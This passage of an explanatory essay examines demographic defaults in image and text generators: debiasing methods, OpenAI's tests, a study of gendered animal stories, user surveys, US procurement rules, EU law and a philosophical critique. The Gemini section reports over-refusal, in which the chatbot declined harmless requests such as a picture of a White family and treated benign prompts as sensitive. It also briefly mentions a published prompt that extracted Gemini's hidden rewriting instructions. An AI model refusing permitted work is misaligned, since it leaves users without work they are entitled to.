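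They also sorted 210 pictures of chief executives by their resemblance to pictures of named groups. The share sorted as White men fell from 86 to 24 per cent, but equal shares for each of GPT-4o's usual three genders and seven racial categories would have brought it down to about 5 per cent, if the program drew gender and race independently. Either the image model did not fully follow the added words, or the sorting method mislabelled many pictures.

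Target-based prompting, which Nizam and Davis published in April 2026, leaves less to chance. The user or a language model supplies a target share for each group. The program then multiplies each share by the number of pictures wanted, rounds the results to whole numbers, and writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin".

Rounding can exclude small groups from every set of pictures. In a set of four, any group with a share below 12.5 per cent rounds down to zero. With the shares the system returned for doctors in the printed example, every set of four would contain two White doctors, one Asian doctor, one from the "other" category and no Black doctors. Random sampling would leave Black doctors out of most sets, but not all of them. The researchers generated 50 pictures at a time, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

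When the target was equal shares, the method worked well on skin tone, the trait Nizam and Davis measured. In pictures of ten high-status jobs, the share of the second-lightest of six skin types fell from 69 to 27 per cent, and the combined share of the two darkest rose from under 2 to 30 per cent. To calculate the overall error, they group skin tones into light, medium and dark, square the difference between each group's share and one third, and add the squares. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 for a set with only one skin tone. Across 30 occupations, the average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. It also fell on three other image models, for example from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo.

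The language model adds 300 to 500 milliseconds for each new prompt, which is short compared with the time it takes to generate a picture. Nizam and Davis did not check whether words such as "dark skin" also change a person's clothing, expression or surroundings. It is harder to assess whether the pictures match targets taken from labour statistics, because those statistics count race and the researchers measured skin tone. They could report only whether the pictures moved in the expected direction.

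### Guidance, learned prompts and retraining

Two older methods steer the model without rewording the prompt. One of them, Fair Diffusion, uses a table of groups to favour. At each drawing step, it pushes the unfinished picture towards the less common group and away from the more common one. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, so customers of a closed service can't use it.

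An image model converts a prompt into lists of numbers before it draws anything. ITI-GEN learns extra numbers for each group from reference pictures and attaches them to the prompt, leaving the image model unchanged. Its creators argued that pictures can convey some traits better than words. Developers who use ITI-GEN must first collect pictures and run a training step.

Nizam and Davis compared both methods with their own method and with EntiGen, which adds fixed descriptions to the prompt. The table shows each method's error when the target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin.

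| Status of job | No steering | EntiGen | ITI-GEN | Fair Diffusion | Target-based prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.179 | 0.305 | 0.344 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate | 0.122 | 0.294 | 0.274 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low | 0.087 | 0.535 | 0.388 | 0.170 | 0.039 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the distribution less even than it was without steering. With EntiGen, between 77 and 93 per cent of the people had dark skin, depending on the status of the job. Nizam and Davis attribute this to people often mentioning dark skin in captions but seldom light skin, which makes a model respond more strongly to descriptions of dark skin. This explanation fits the fact that people mention a mechanic's gender in captions more often when the mechanic is a woman, but Nizam and Davis did not test it.

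Fair Diffusion did best on moderate-status jobs but made the skew worse for low-status jobs. The model already drew many people with dark skin in those jobs, and Fair Diffusion made it draw even more. A correction that assumes which group is missing can increase a skew when the assumption is wrong. The researchers behind this comparison tested their own method against its rivals on a single image model, so an independent test might rank the methods differently.

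A developer can also retrain the model with a distributional loss, which scores a whole batch of pictures. Ordinary training scores one picture at a time, but no single picture of a male doctor is wrong. With a distributional loss, the model generates a batch, a classifier labels the people in it, and a program measures the distance between each group's share and the target. Training then adjusts the model to reduce that distance. Jung and colleagues use their measure of the largest gap across many groups as the score. They report that their method produces more balanced pictures than earlier methods and maintains image quality.

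A retrained model works without changes to the user's prompt, which avoids added delay and the risk that an added word will affect the wrong person. But the target is built into the model, so changing it means training again. The classifier's errors also affect what the model learns. Small groups are particularly difficult because the score for any one batch is weak evidence of whether the model draws them often enough. If a group should appear in 1 per cent of pictures, even a model that meets the target exactly will leave it out of 79 per cent of batches of 24.

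### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people. Within three weeks, users had shared its pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributes these pictures to prompt rewriting and mentions a request for German soldiers of the 1930s that produced no White people.

The evidence for a hidden instruction came from outside Google. About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, published a prompt that made Gemini reveal the text it sent to the image model. Maginative reports that Gostev saw that Google's changes explicitly added different ethnicities. The AI Incident Database report gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the added terms.

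Gemini also refused some requests. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who asked for a picture of a White family. Gemini replied that it could not make images that specified ethnicity or race, but it produced a picture when asked for a Black family. Google suspended all pictures of people while it worked on a new version.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants to see that range. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts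 as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

These two faults need different remedies. Gemini produced the false historical pictures by filling in details that the prompt had already settled. Checking whether the prompt left identity open would have prevented many of them, and Raghavan's account of how Gemini should behave distinguishes between open and settled prompts. The refusals were a form of omission. Users who get an unsuitable default can usually name the group they want, but Gemini refused requests for pictures of White people.

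Dave Willner, who formerly led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people responsible at Google probably hadn't had the resources to do it in the time available. He was guessing from outside the company, but his account fits OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 3, for which a more careful rewriting system existed but cost more to run.

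### How much accuracy diversity prompts cost

The pictures that made Gemini notorious don't show how often such errors happen. In a study of historical pictures, Wan and colleagues estimated that asking DALL·E 3 for diversity lowered its accuracy on race by eight or nine percentage points. But its accuracy was only about 65 per cent with plain prompts, so much of the inaccuracy did not come from asking for diversity.

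OpenAI later ran its own test of historical accuracy on 4o image generation, which replaced DALL·E 3 as the image generator in ChatGPT. The test used prompts that leave no room for variation, such as "the founding fathers". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the new model drew people with the expected traits 97 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for DALL·E 3.

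The gap between OpenAI's 92 per cent and the 65 per cent in Wan and colleagues' study suggests that OpenAI's test was much easier. The scores also measure different things, since Wan and colleagues checked each of seven racial groups separately for every event. A model can do well on the American founders and still get the participants in a less famous event wrong. OpenAI also did not compare prompts with and without a request for diversity, so its results can't show how much such a request reduces the newer model's accuracy.

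### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Text models can leave a character's gender unstated, an option image models mostly lack. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh tested what happens to female characters when models have this option. They chose talking animals because they expected developers to have paid less attention to animal characters than to doctors or flight attendants, and because children's books about animals have a stronger male bias than those about people.

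Each model had to continue, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal said "I must go to the river" and then arrived there. The researchers varied the animal (seven options), the place (four options) and the temperature. They generated 50 stories for each combination, for a total of 23,800 from six models. A program found the pronouns that referred to the animal, and the researchers checked it against 200 stories they had labelled by hand. They also reviewed the stories it had classed as neutral or without pronouns.

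The animal was masculine in 40.6 per cent of the stories and feminine in 2.2 per cent. In the rest, the model used "it" or repeated a name such as "the pig". The table includes the answers of 1,327 people who completed nearly the same story for an earlier project.

| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
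| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

More than half of the 513 feminine characters were cats. Each animal appeared in 3,400 stories, but only 43 rabbits, 19 dogs and 8 bears were feminine. Changing the temperature made little difference. The neutral stories did not add non-binary characters, since only two stories in the whole set used "they" for a single animal.

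In stories about a river, people wrote feminine characters nearly five times as often as the models, whose feminine share was 2.8 per cent. Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character, but that figure includes the models' stories on other subjects, while the people wrote only about a river. The people were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, so they may not represent writers in general.

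The study's title blames neutrality, but its figures suggest that neutrality is only part of the cause. When people gave the animal a gender, they made it feminine 25 per cent of the time. The models gave it a gender in 34.4 per cent of river stories, so if they had made it feminine at the same rate, about 9 per cent of all river stories would have had a feminine animal. Greater use of neutral wording can explain a fall from 13.4 to about 9 per cent, but not the further fall to 2.8 per cent.

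Part of the explanation could be that the models used neutral wording mainly for animals that people often imagine as female. They did so for nearly all birds and most cats. But this can't explain the dogs, for which the models had a stronger masculine default than people did. In the river stories, the models were less likely than people to leave a dog's gender unstated (36 per cent compared with 43), yet they hardly ever wrote a female dog, while people made 12.7 per cent of their dogs female.

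The models also don't show a simple trade-off between neutral and feminine characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest feminine share, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest feminine shares. Neutrality clearly makes the skew harder to notice. A parent who reads a few of OLMo 3's stories will mostly see animals called "it", and may not realise that the gendered ones are usually male.

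The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to prefer neutral wording to avoid gender bias. They inferred this from the outputs and from the differences between models, and they acknowledge that training data or model design might also explain those differences. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, called the idea "our hypothesis" in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) and added that researchers can only test such models from the outside. OLMo 3 is an exception, because researchers can compare versions of it from different stages of tuning. Running the same story prompt on those versions would show whether tuning made the animals in its stories gender-neutral.

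Finkley and colleagues want developers to spread characters more evenly across genders, with neutral characters as one of several options. That would be a form of uniform target, and someone would still have to decide how large the neutral share should be.

### Corrections that miss other groups

A correction usually covers the categories its designers thought of. FairT2I was supposed to avoid a fixed list by having a language model find the categories each prompt left open. The instructions included an example list of races to show the answer format: white, black, asian, latino, indigenous, mixed-race and other. GPT-4o returned exactly those seven for 130 of 131 professions, and DeepSeek-V3, the study's other language model, returned them for 129. Middle Eastern people were missing from the example, so the program almost never specified them by name.

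Differences between the lists also affected the pictures. For 98 professions, GPT-4o listed young adults, middle-aged people and elderly people. DeepSeek-V3 listed only the first two for 106 professions, so giving each listed age group an equal share left out elderly people. For 35 professions, DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender, despite instructions to leave out any category with a single value, so a random draw always selected that gender.

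Without steering, at least 95 per cent of the nurses in the pictures resembled women. With DeepSeek-V3's lists, at least 94 per cent still did. With GPT-4o's lists, at least 45 per cent resembled men. The DeepSeek-V3 result is better described as a failure to correct the gender imbalance, since women already dominated the unsteered pictures. Sakurai and Sato describe it as overcorrection in favour of women. The racial mix did change, so a test of race alone would have missed the problem.

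OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation, a commercial product, show a similar unevenness. The tests used underspecified prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". The table gives the results for pictures showing only one person.

| Share of pictures | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
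| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

The newer model drew far more Black people but fewer East Asian people. Together, East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian people made up about 4 per cent of its pictures, although roughly half of humanity lives in those parts of Asia. Prompt rewriting also did poorly. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, which was supposed to diversify the prompts, 90 per cent of the people in the pictures were still White.

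OpenAI also generated 20 pictures for each prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced more than one gender or race. For race, the share rose from 52 to 85 per cent. This test is easy to pass, since a model that showed White people 95 per cent of the time would still include someone else in 64 per cent of sets of 20. For gender, only 46 per cent of prompts passed. If every prompt had the model's overall 21 per cent chance of showing a woman, fewer than one set in a hundred would contain only men. The model must have shown the same gender almost every time for many prompts, as text models do for many occupations.

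OpenAI writes that no single balance of gender or race is correct, but it plans to count higher entropy as progress, which in effect favours equal shares. In the same document, it describes an eventual goal of fitting pictures of unspecified people to the user's location, which could require very unequal shares. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI had adjusted the instructions for rewriting prompts, but for 4o it planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training instead.

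OpenAI reported in 2023 that DALL·E 3 tended to draw young people, and that it associated blindness and deafness with objects that might not represent people with those disabilities. The 2025 tests covered gender, race and skin tone but not age or disability, so they don't show whether either problem improved.

Since then, OpenAI has published less about who appears in its models' pictures. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, report how often the models produced sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden pictures. Neither includes a test of the gender, race or age of the people shown when the prompt leaves these unspecified.

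Google's documentation has a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), published in February, recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes", the kind of picture that had embarrassed the company two years earlier. The card reports how raters scored the model's pictures and edits, but not which people it depicts by default. The known limitations it lists include blurry small text and inconsistent characters, but not missing groups. Google has since updated its image models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Nano Banana 2.1 dated October 2026.

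The companies may still run such tests privately. But OpenAI's last detailed figures on prompts that don't specify a person's race or gender date from March 2025 and describe a model it has since replaced. They can't show whether its current models still leave out Southeast Asian people or draw only one gender for most prompts.

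## Who sets the target: users, developers and governments

Someone has to choose the defaults, even when developers publish nothing about them. Users, governments and the missing groups each have some claim to make that choice instead of developers.

### What 719 Americans chose

Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 Americans, a sample that reflected the country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 questions about real proportions, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Six questions were about the roles in the study, and the other nine were included to hide its purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people in one of the six roles, ranging from no women to ten women, and picked the mix they found appropriate.

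On average, participants picked a mix close to the one they believed to be real. Among those who didn't think the real split was equal, only 5 per cent picked five women and five men, fewer than the 9 per cent expected if everyone had picked at random. Another 12 per cent wanted the rarer gender to be the majority, and 26 per cent matched their own estimate exactly. A further 14 per cent wanted only the typical gender, which would remove women from pictures of firefighters.

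Women and men gave similar answers on average, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. Richter and colleagues conclude that users prefer pictures that reflect reality as they perceive it, and that equal shares and deliberate over-representation have little influence on their judgements.

The results for individual roles are less uniform. The table compares each participant's chosen mix with the same person's estimate of the real one.

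| Role | Average estimate of men | Matched own estimate | Wanted more of the rarer gender | Wanted fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80% | 18% | 64% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 28% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 21% | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 39% | 32% |

(The remaining participants thought the split was equal or named the wrong gender as the majority. The study's word for the fourth role is "kindergartner", which to Americans usually means a child, but the low estimate of men suggests that participants understood it as a teacher.)

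Nearly two thirds of the participants who judged chief executives wanted more women than they believed there were. On average, they thought 20 per cent of chief executives were women and wanted 34 per cent. For firefighters, the average choice was close to the average estimate, partly because some people wanted more women and others wanted fewer.

Richter and colleagues argue that 26 per cent understates the support for realistic pictures. About half of the participants picked a mix that had the same majority as their estimate but didn't match it exactly, and two thirds of these were off by only one person in ten. Some may have forgotten their earlier answer. If everyone who was off by one had meant to match their estimate, about 60 per cent of participants would have favoured realistic shares.

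However, forgetting cannot explain the whole pattern. Participants gave nearly the same estimates for chief executives and firefighters, so forgetting should have affected both roles similarly. But among people who kept men in the majority without matching their estimate, most wanted more women than they had estimated as chief executives and fewer as firefighters.

### Beliefs and official figures

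A developer that matched outputs exactly to labour statistics would show fewer female chief executives and male nurses than participants wanted. Participants wanted women to be 34 per cent of chief executives, about three times their share among the heads of the 500 largest American companies, although the comparison is imperfect because the survey asked about chief executives in general. They estimated that 24 per cent of nurses were men and wanted about a third, whereas the official figure for registered nurses is 13 per cent.

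Preferences based on beliefs may also depend on the pictures people have already seen. Glickman and Sharot's experiment suggests that people learn such proportions partly from generated pictures. If they also want pictures to match what they have learned, a skewed model could be part of the reason they prefer skewed pictures. Richter and colleagues suggest studying this kind of feedback and testing whether people change their minds after thinking about the principles behind the different targets.

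The survey included only women and men, so respondents could not ask for a non-binary person, and it did not test race or disability. It also showed ten people side by side, whereas a user who receives one picture at a time never sees a proportion and might care less about it.

### Asking the missing groups

A representative survey includes few members of small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of Americans would supply about seven of the 719 participants, or roughly one for each role. Even if all seven wanted their group to appear more often, the average would hardly change.

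Studies that recruit members of such groups have mostly asked how they feel about the pictures or how they want to look in them. One participant in the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, the Indian city-dweller, came close to giving a number. He had hoped that one or two of 50 pictures would look like him, which is 2 to 4 per cent and much closer to a guaranteed minimum than to equal shares.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, gives three disability organisations more control over the standard. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, and the other two represent people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the United States. In each organisation, a designated leader worked with members to choose 400 real photographs, sort them into themes such as education and employment,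 and describe what mattered in each one. Three image models then generated pictures from 100 of the descriptions, and the leader rated them from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community.

The organisations wanted more than accuracy. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted braille displays drawn correctly and pictures of blind students in education and careers. Many people in Kenya believe that educating blind children is pointless because they will have few job prospects, and the organisation hoped the pictures would counter this belief. A developer that only matched its pictures to current employment figures could miss that aim.

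The researchers trained a model for each organisation to predict its leader's ratings. These models matched the ratings significantly better than widely used automatic measures did, but this doesn't show that they match the views of everyone the leader represents. The researchers chose a single rater because each leader had first built a consensus with members. The method also takes a lot of work from each organisation. Predictions became dependable at around 300 ratings, and the model for one organisation that supplied fewer was unreliable.

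These ratings concern the way disabled people look when the prompt asks for them, so they don't determine how many should appear when someone asks for "a teacher".

### What the United States requires of its suppliers

The American rules were partly a response to pictures like those that embarrassed Google in 2024. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, one major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the American founders and Vikings, and another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. The order treats "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls a destructive ideology.

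Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and does not correct the fault may have to pay for removing its product. The order does not regulate sales to private customers.

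The order's best argument is about historical pictures, where the prompt already settles who should appear. But a prompt for "a doctor" has no single factually correct answer, and the order doesn't specify what share of doctors should be women. Because the order is aimed at intentional changes, a developer that adds "female" to half of its prompts might break the rule. A developer whose model draws 98 male surgeons in a hundred by accident probably would not, although leaving that skew in place once the developer knows about it is also a choice.

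The order may still allow a developer to diversify its outputs openly. It lets suppliers meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A company that published its diversity instructions could argue that users can readily see the judgement behind them. An agency could answer that the order also forbids models that manipulate responses in favour of DEI, even if the company discloses this.

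The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new contract for a language model to cover both principles. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and create a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies need to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", even though image generators produced the altered historical figures that the order cites. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

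Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and scrutinising existing contracts only weakly. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

Agencies were still implementing the rules in late 2026. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon told purchasing officials in a 20 October memo that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract language they could adapt.

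The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, chose milder wording. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised an earlier draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points. The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual requests accurately. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time.

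The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to its government-wide supply contracts on 6 November, and formal rulemaking has yet to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### What European law may require

European discrimination law focuses on the effects on protected groups. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as racial origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that direct discrimination doesn't require intent under EU law either. A developer therefore could not defend a skewed model simply by showing that nobody had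 planned the skew.

It is harder to show that a missing group has suffered discrimination in the legal sense. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she can compare her treatment with a man's. But a woman and a man who ask an image model for "a doctor" get the same kind of pictures, so the woman cannot easily show that the company gave her a worse service. Her complaint is about what the pictures imply about women, which is the same for every user.

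In *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) distinguish demeaning content, which can do harm in a single output, from "inadequate representation", which becomes visible only across many outputs. They find that the existing legal categories of direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and harassment sometimes fit generative AI poorly, and they propose changing the law to cover intangible harms. They also want the companies that develop a model and those that deploy it to be jointly and severally liable, so that an injured person could claim full compensation from either.

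Even a court that accepted such a claim would need a target. Hacker and colleagues write that appropriate representation could mean matching the current distribution or showing genders equally. One option they list is "a corridor of permissible output", which could set a range instead of a single share. If the law allowed anything between women's current share of a profession and half, for example, developers could choose either a proportional or a uniform target, but a model that never drew women would break the rule. The legislator would still have to choose the limits and the categories.

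The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. Its provisions on discrimination mostly don't cover generative models, which fall under separate rules that mostly leave discrimination out.

Discrimination law in the United States has already led a company to move its outputs towards a target, though the case concerned who received an opportunity rather than how groups were depicted. After a dispute over discriminatory advertising, Meta added a second algorithm to its advertising system so that the people who saw certain ads more closely matched the full population eligible to see them. That target was easier to justify than one for pictures of doctors, because what the ad offered determined who was eligible.

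A developer that sells in both Europe and the United States could face conflicting demands. Adding women to pictures of executives might help it answer a discrimination claim in Europe but make an American agency suspect an ideological judgement. OMB's guidance allows agencies to ask suppliers about any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations.

### Developer defaults and user settings

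Some default is unavoidable, and developers are the obvious people to set it because they can measure outputs across millions of prompts and correct faults without waiting for a new law.

The strongest objection to letting developers set the target is that the people a default leaves out often have no way to detect the omission. Gemini's historical errors drew a quick response because a single screenshot could show them. It takes many images to show that a model hardly ever draws Southeast Asian people, so developers face much less pressure to correct an omission than an absurd inclusion. Richter and colleagues recommend that designers who depart from users' expectations state their value judgements openly, but this would help only if the designers also published each group's resulting share of the outputs.

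Letting users choose the target avoids imposing one answer on people with different purposes. A student preparing a talk on inequality can ask for accurate shares of each group, and an advertiser can ask for equal shares. Nizam and Davis built a system that allows both.

But a setting affects only the people who change it. Suppose the default gives 11 per cent women among chief executives, and one user in twenty changes it to 50 per cent. If everyone generates the same number of pictures, women's overall share rises only to 13 per cent:

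0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 50 ≈ 13

Whoever chose the default still decides nearly everything. In Nizam and Davis's tests, their own system defaulted to global statistics wherever it could find them.

A developer could remove the default by making every user choose a target before generating the first picture. This would be fairer, though many people would probably click the first option to get past the question, so the order of the options would matter. It also would not help people who see the pictures later. Readers of a company brochure have no access to its designer's settings, and neither do the people missing from it. Users could also choose to exclude a group entirely. Nizam and Davis accept that their system does not prevent biased targets, since their aim is to make the choice explicit.

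### Giving authority to the groups themselves

Members of a missing group know things that developers and most users don't, as the Kenyan organisation's wish for pictures of blind students illustrates. They also bear much of the harm, so they have a stronger claim to be heard than someone who only wants a picture for a slide.

The usual objection is that nobody can speak for a whole group. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* argues that the boundaries of social groups are often contested, that their identities change, and that members disagree about which portrayals are accurate. An organisation's leader may speak for its active members but not for people who never joined. The problem is serious but not decisive, because trade unions and patients' associations also represent people who disagree. A developer could consult several organisations and publish their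 disagreements.

A more basic difficulty is that shares must add up to 100 per cent. If 15 groups each asked for a tenth of the pictures, their requests would total 150 per cent, and somebody outside the groups would have to decide between them. Participation is therefore better suited to deciding how a group appears, or to reporting that it is missing, than to setting its exact share.

### Giving authority to governments

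A law can bind companies that would rather do nothing, and elected legislators have a better claim than a product team to settle a dispute about values. Legislators can also hear from groups too small to matter commercially.

But governments have their own interest in how models portray society. The American order classes changes to racial representation as ideology, and a later president could replace it with one that requires such changes. Companies would then change who appears in pictures because of an election, even though neither the professions nor the evidence about harm had changed. The risk is greater where officials can decide later what counts as a violation. GSA's clause, for example, lets the government assess models for "other factors determined by the Government".

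Regulators also need tests that detect the problem. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which a discriminatory system could pass common tests because they don't match the aims of regulation. A system that leaves out groups could also pass if a rule relied on a test as easy as OpenAI's check for more than one race in 20 pictures.

A narrower law could require disclosure without choosing a target. Developers would generate a fixed number of pictures and stories for a published list of underspecified prompts, then report who appeared and what shares they had aimed for. Supporters of accurate shares and supporters of equal shares could both use these figures. Both legal approaches include something similar, since the American order accepts disclosure as a form of compliance and Hacker and colleagues call for mandatory testing and audits.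 Someone would still have to choose the prompts and the categories, and the reports would omit any group without a category.

OMB's current minimum requirements would not produce these figures. They require agencies to request a usage policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to send feedback. An agency that asked for the same documents when buying an image generator could receive a card that lacks these figures, as OpenAI's and Google's recent cards do.

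## The objection that matching a distribution is the wrong aim

Disclosure rules, user settings and published targets all treat inclusion as a question of what share of a model's output each group should have. Severin Engelmann and Daniel Susser dispute this in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (August 2026). They argue that depictions should be judged by whether they are just, and that output can match real-world shares exactly and still be unjust.

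### From accuracy to equal standing

The argument has four premises:

1. Generative models express judgements about social groups. A credit-scoring model estimates one thing about an applicant, but a generated picture of a "professional" woman conveys an idea of what such a woman looks like.
2. Justice requires equal social standing as well as a fair division of money and opportunities.
3. Researchers often judge depictions of groups by their accuracy, for example by comparing them with surveys of the group's members.
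4. Accuracy and equal standing can come apart. A false depiction may leave a group's standing untouched, and a true one may lower it.

Engelmann and Susser conclude that people should judge a depiction by whether it helps or hinders everyone's ability to take part in society as equals.

The premise about accuracy limits the argument's scope. A developer that draws equal numbers of female and male chief executives, or deliberately over-represents women, isn't trying to be accurate, so the argument applies most directly to proportional targets. Much of the paper is also about how models portray a culture's values and symbols rather than how often its members appear.

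The idea of equal standing comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who calls it parity of participation. She gave an early statement of the theory in *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (1996), a set of lectures at Stanford. In a 2003 book that Engelmann and Susser quote, she writes that justice requires arrangements that let all adult members of society "interact with one another as peers".

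The objective condition for parity is that people have enough material resources to deal with others as peers. The intersubjective condition rules out "institutionalized norms that systematically depreciate some categories of people". Under such norms, people may exaggerate how much a group differs from everyone else, or fail to acknowledge what is distinctive about it.

A person can lack one condition and have the other. Fraser's example is a Black Wall Street banker who has plenty of money but struggles to get a taxi. A worker laid off because the company moves production elsewhere may lose income but not respect. On this theory, more varied pictures of nurses would not raise nurses' pay, and higher pay would not by itself end the association between nursing and women.

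The theory also gives grounds for rejecting some demands. White supremacists may say that living alongside people they consider inferior damages their self-esteem, but accommodating them would lower other people's standing. The same test applies within a group, so a religious minority could not claim recognition for a practice that subordinates its own women.

### Three charges against accuracy

Engelmann and Susser's first objection is that accurate output can preserve an unjust pattern, as in Noble's image searches for doctors and nurses. They think the public should decide collectively whether a model should show a more equal world instead.

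Aiming for accuracy also doesn't settle who may speak for a group. A company can invite members of the group to help, but it usually chooses the participants, decides what they may discuss and controls whether their views change the model. Participation can therefore range from token consultation to real influence. Engelmann and Susser still value it, partly because it exposes political choices that a claim of accuracy would hide.

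They consider their third objection the deepest. Before a developer can portray a group accurately, somebody has to define the group, choose the symbols that stand for it and decide how to handle disagreement among its members. These choices are contested and keep changing, so any fixed description favours some members' version of the group. People may then feel pressure to conform to a description that more powerful members have shaped.

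Preference tuning is an example of this problem because it usually reduces people's judgements to a single reward. Suppose half of a community's raters give a portrayal 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1. The average is 3, the same as if everyone had found it mediocre, so a model trained on that average would learn nothing about the dispute.

This charge is weaker against simple headcounts. A target of 50 per cent women requires a category called "women", but doesn't specify how women dress, speak or think. The charge is stronger where the categories are disputed, particularly against targets of equal shares, which depend on those categories.

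### A default that has to ship tomorrow

Suppose an image model draws only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Engelmann and Susser list this kind of association among the ways a model can undermine parity. Under their standard, the developer therefore has a reason to change the default, and workforce statistics would not justify keeping it.

The standard does not give the developer a way to decide whether women should make up 11 per cent of chief executives (their share at the largest American companies), 34 per cent (the average choice in Richter and colleagues' survey) or half. Engelmann and Susser do not see this as a defect. They quote Fraser's statement that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and hold that people must work out what it requires through public argument. The developer still has to pick a number before that argument is settled, and can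 at most treat it as provisional and open to challenge.

Fraser's principle also leaves open whose society counts. It covers the members of a society, but an image model may have users in nearly every country. In *Disputing the Methods of Justice*, Fraser adds political representation as a third dimension of justice and admits that it is still hard to say who is entitled to parity with whom, and in which interactions. A developer with users in Nigeria and the United States faces that question whenever its model generates an image of a doctor.

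It is also unclear what evidence the standard requires. Engelmann and Susser say that an inaccurate depiction calls for a remedy if someone can reasonably show that it impedes a group's parity. If that requires showing effects on people, the evidence so far is limited. If a demeaning pattern alone is enough, critics need much less evidence, but they have to persuade others that the pattern is demeaning.

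### More women, described differently

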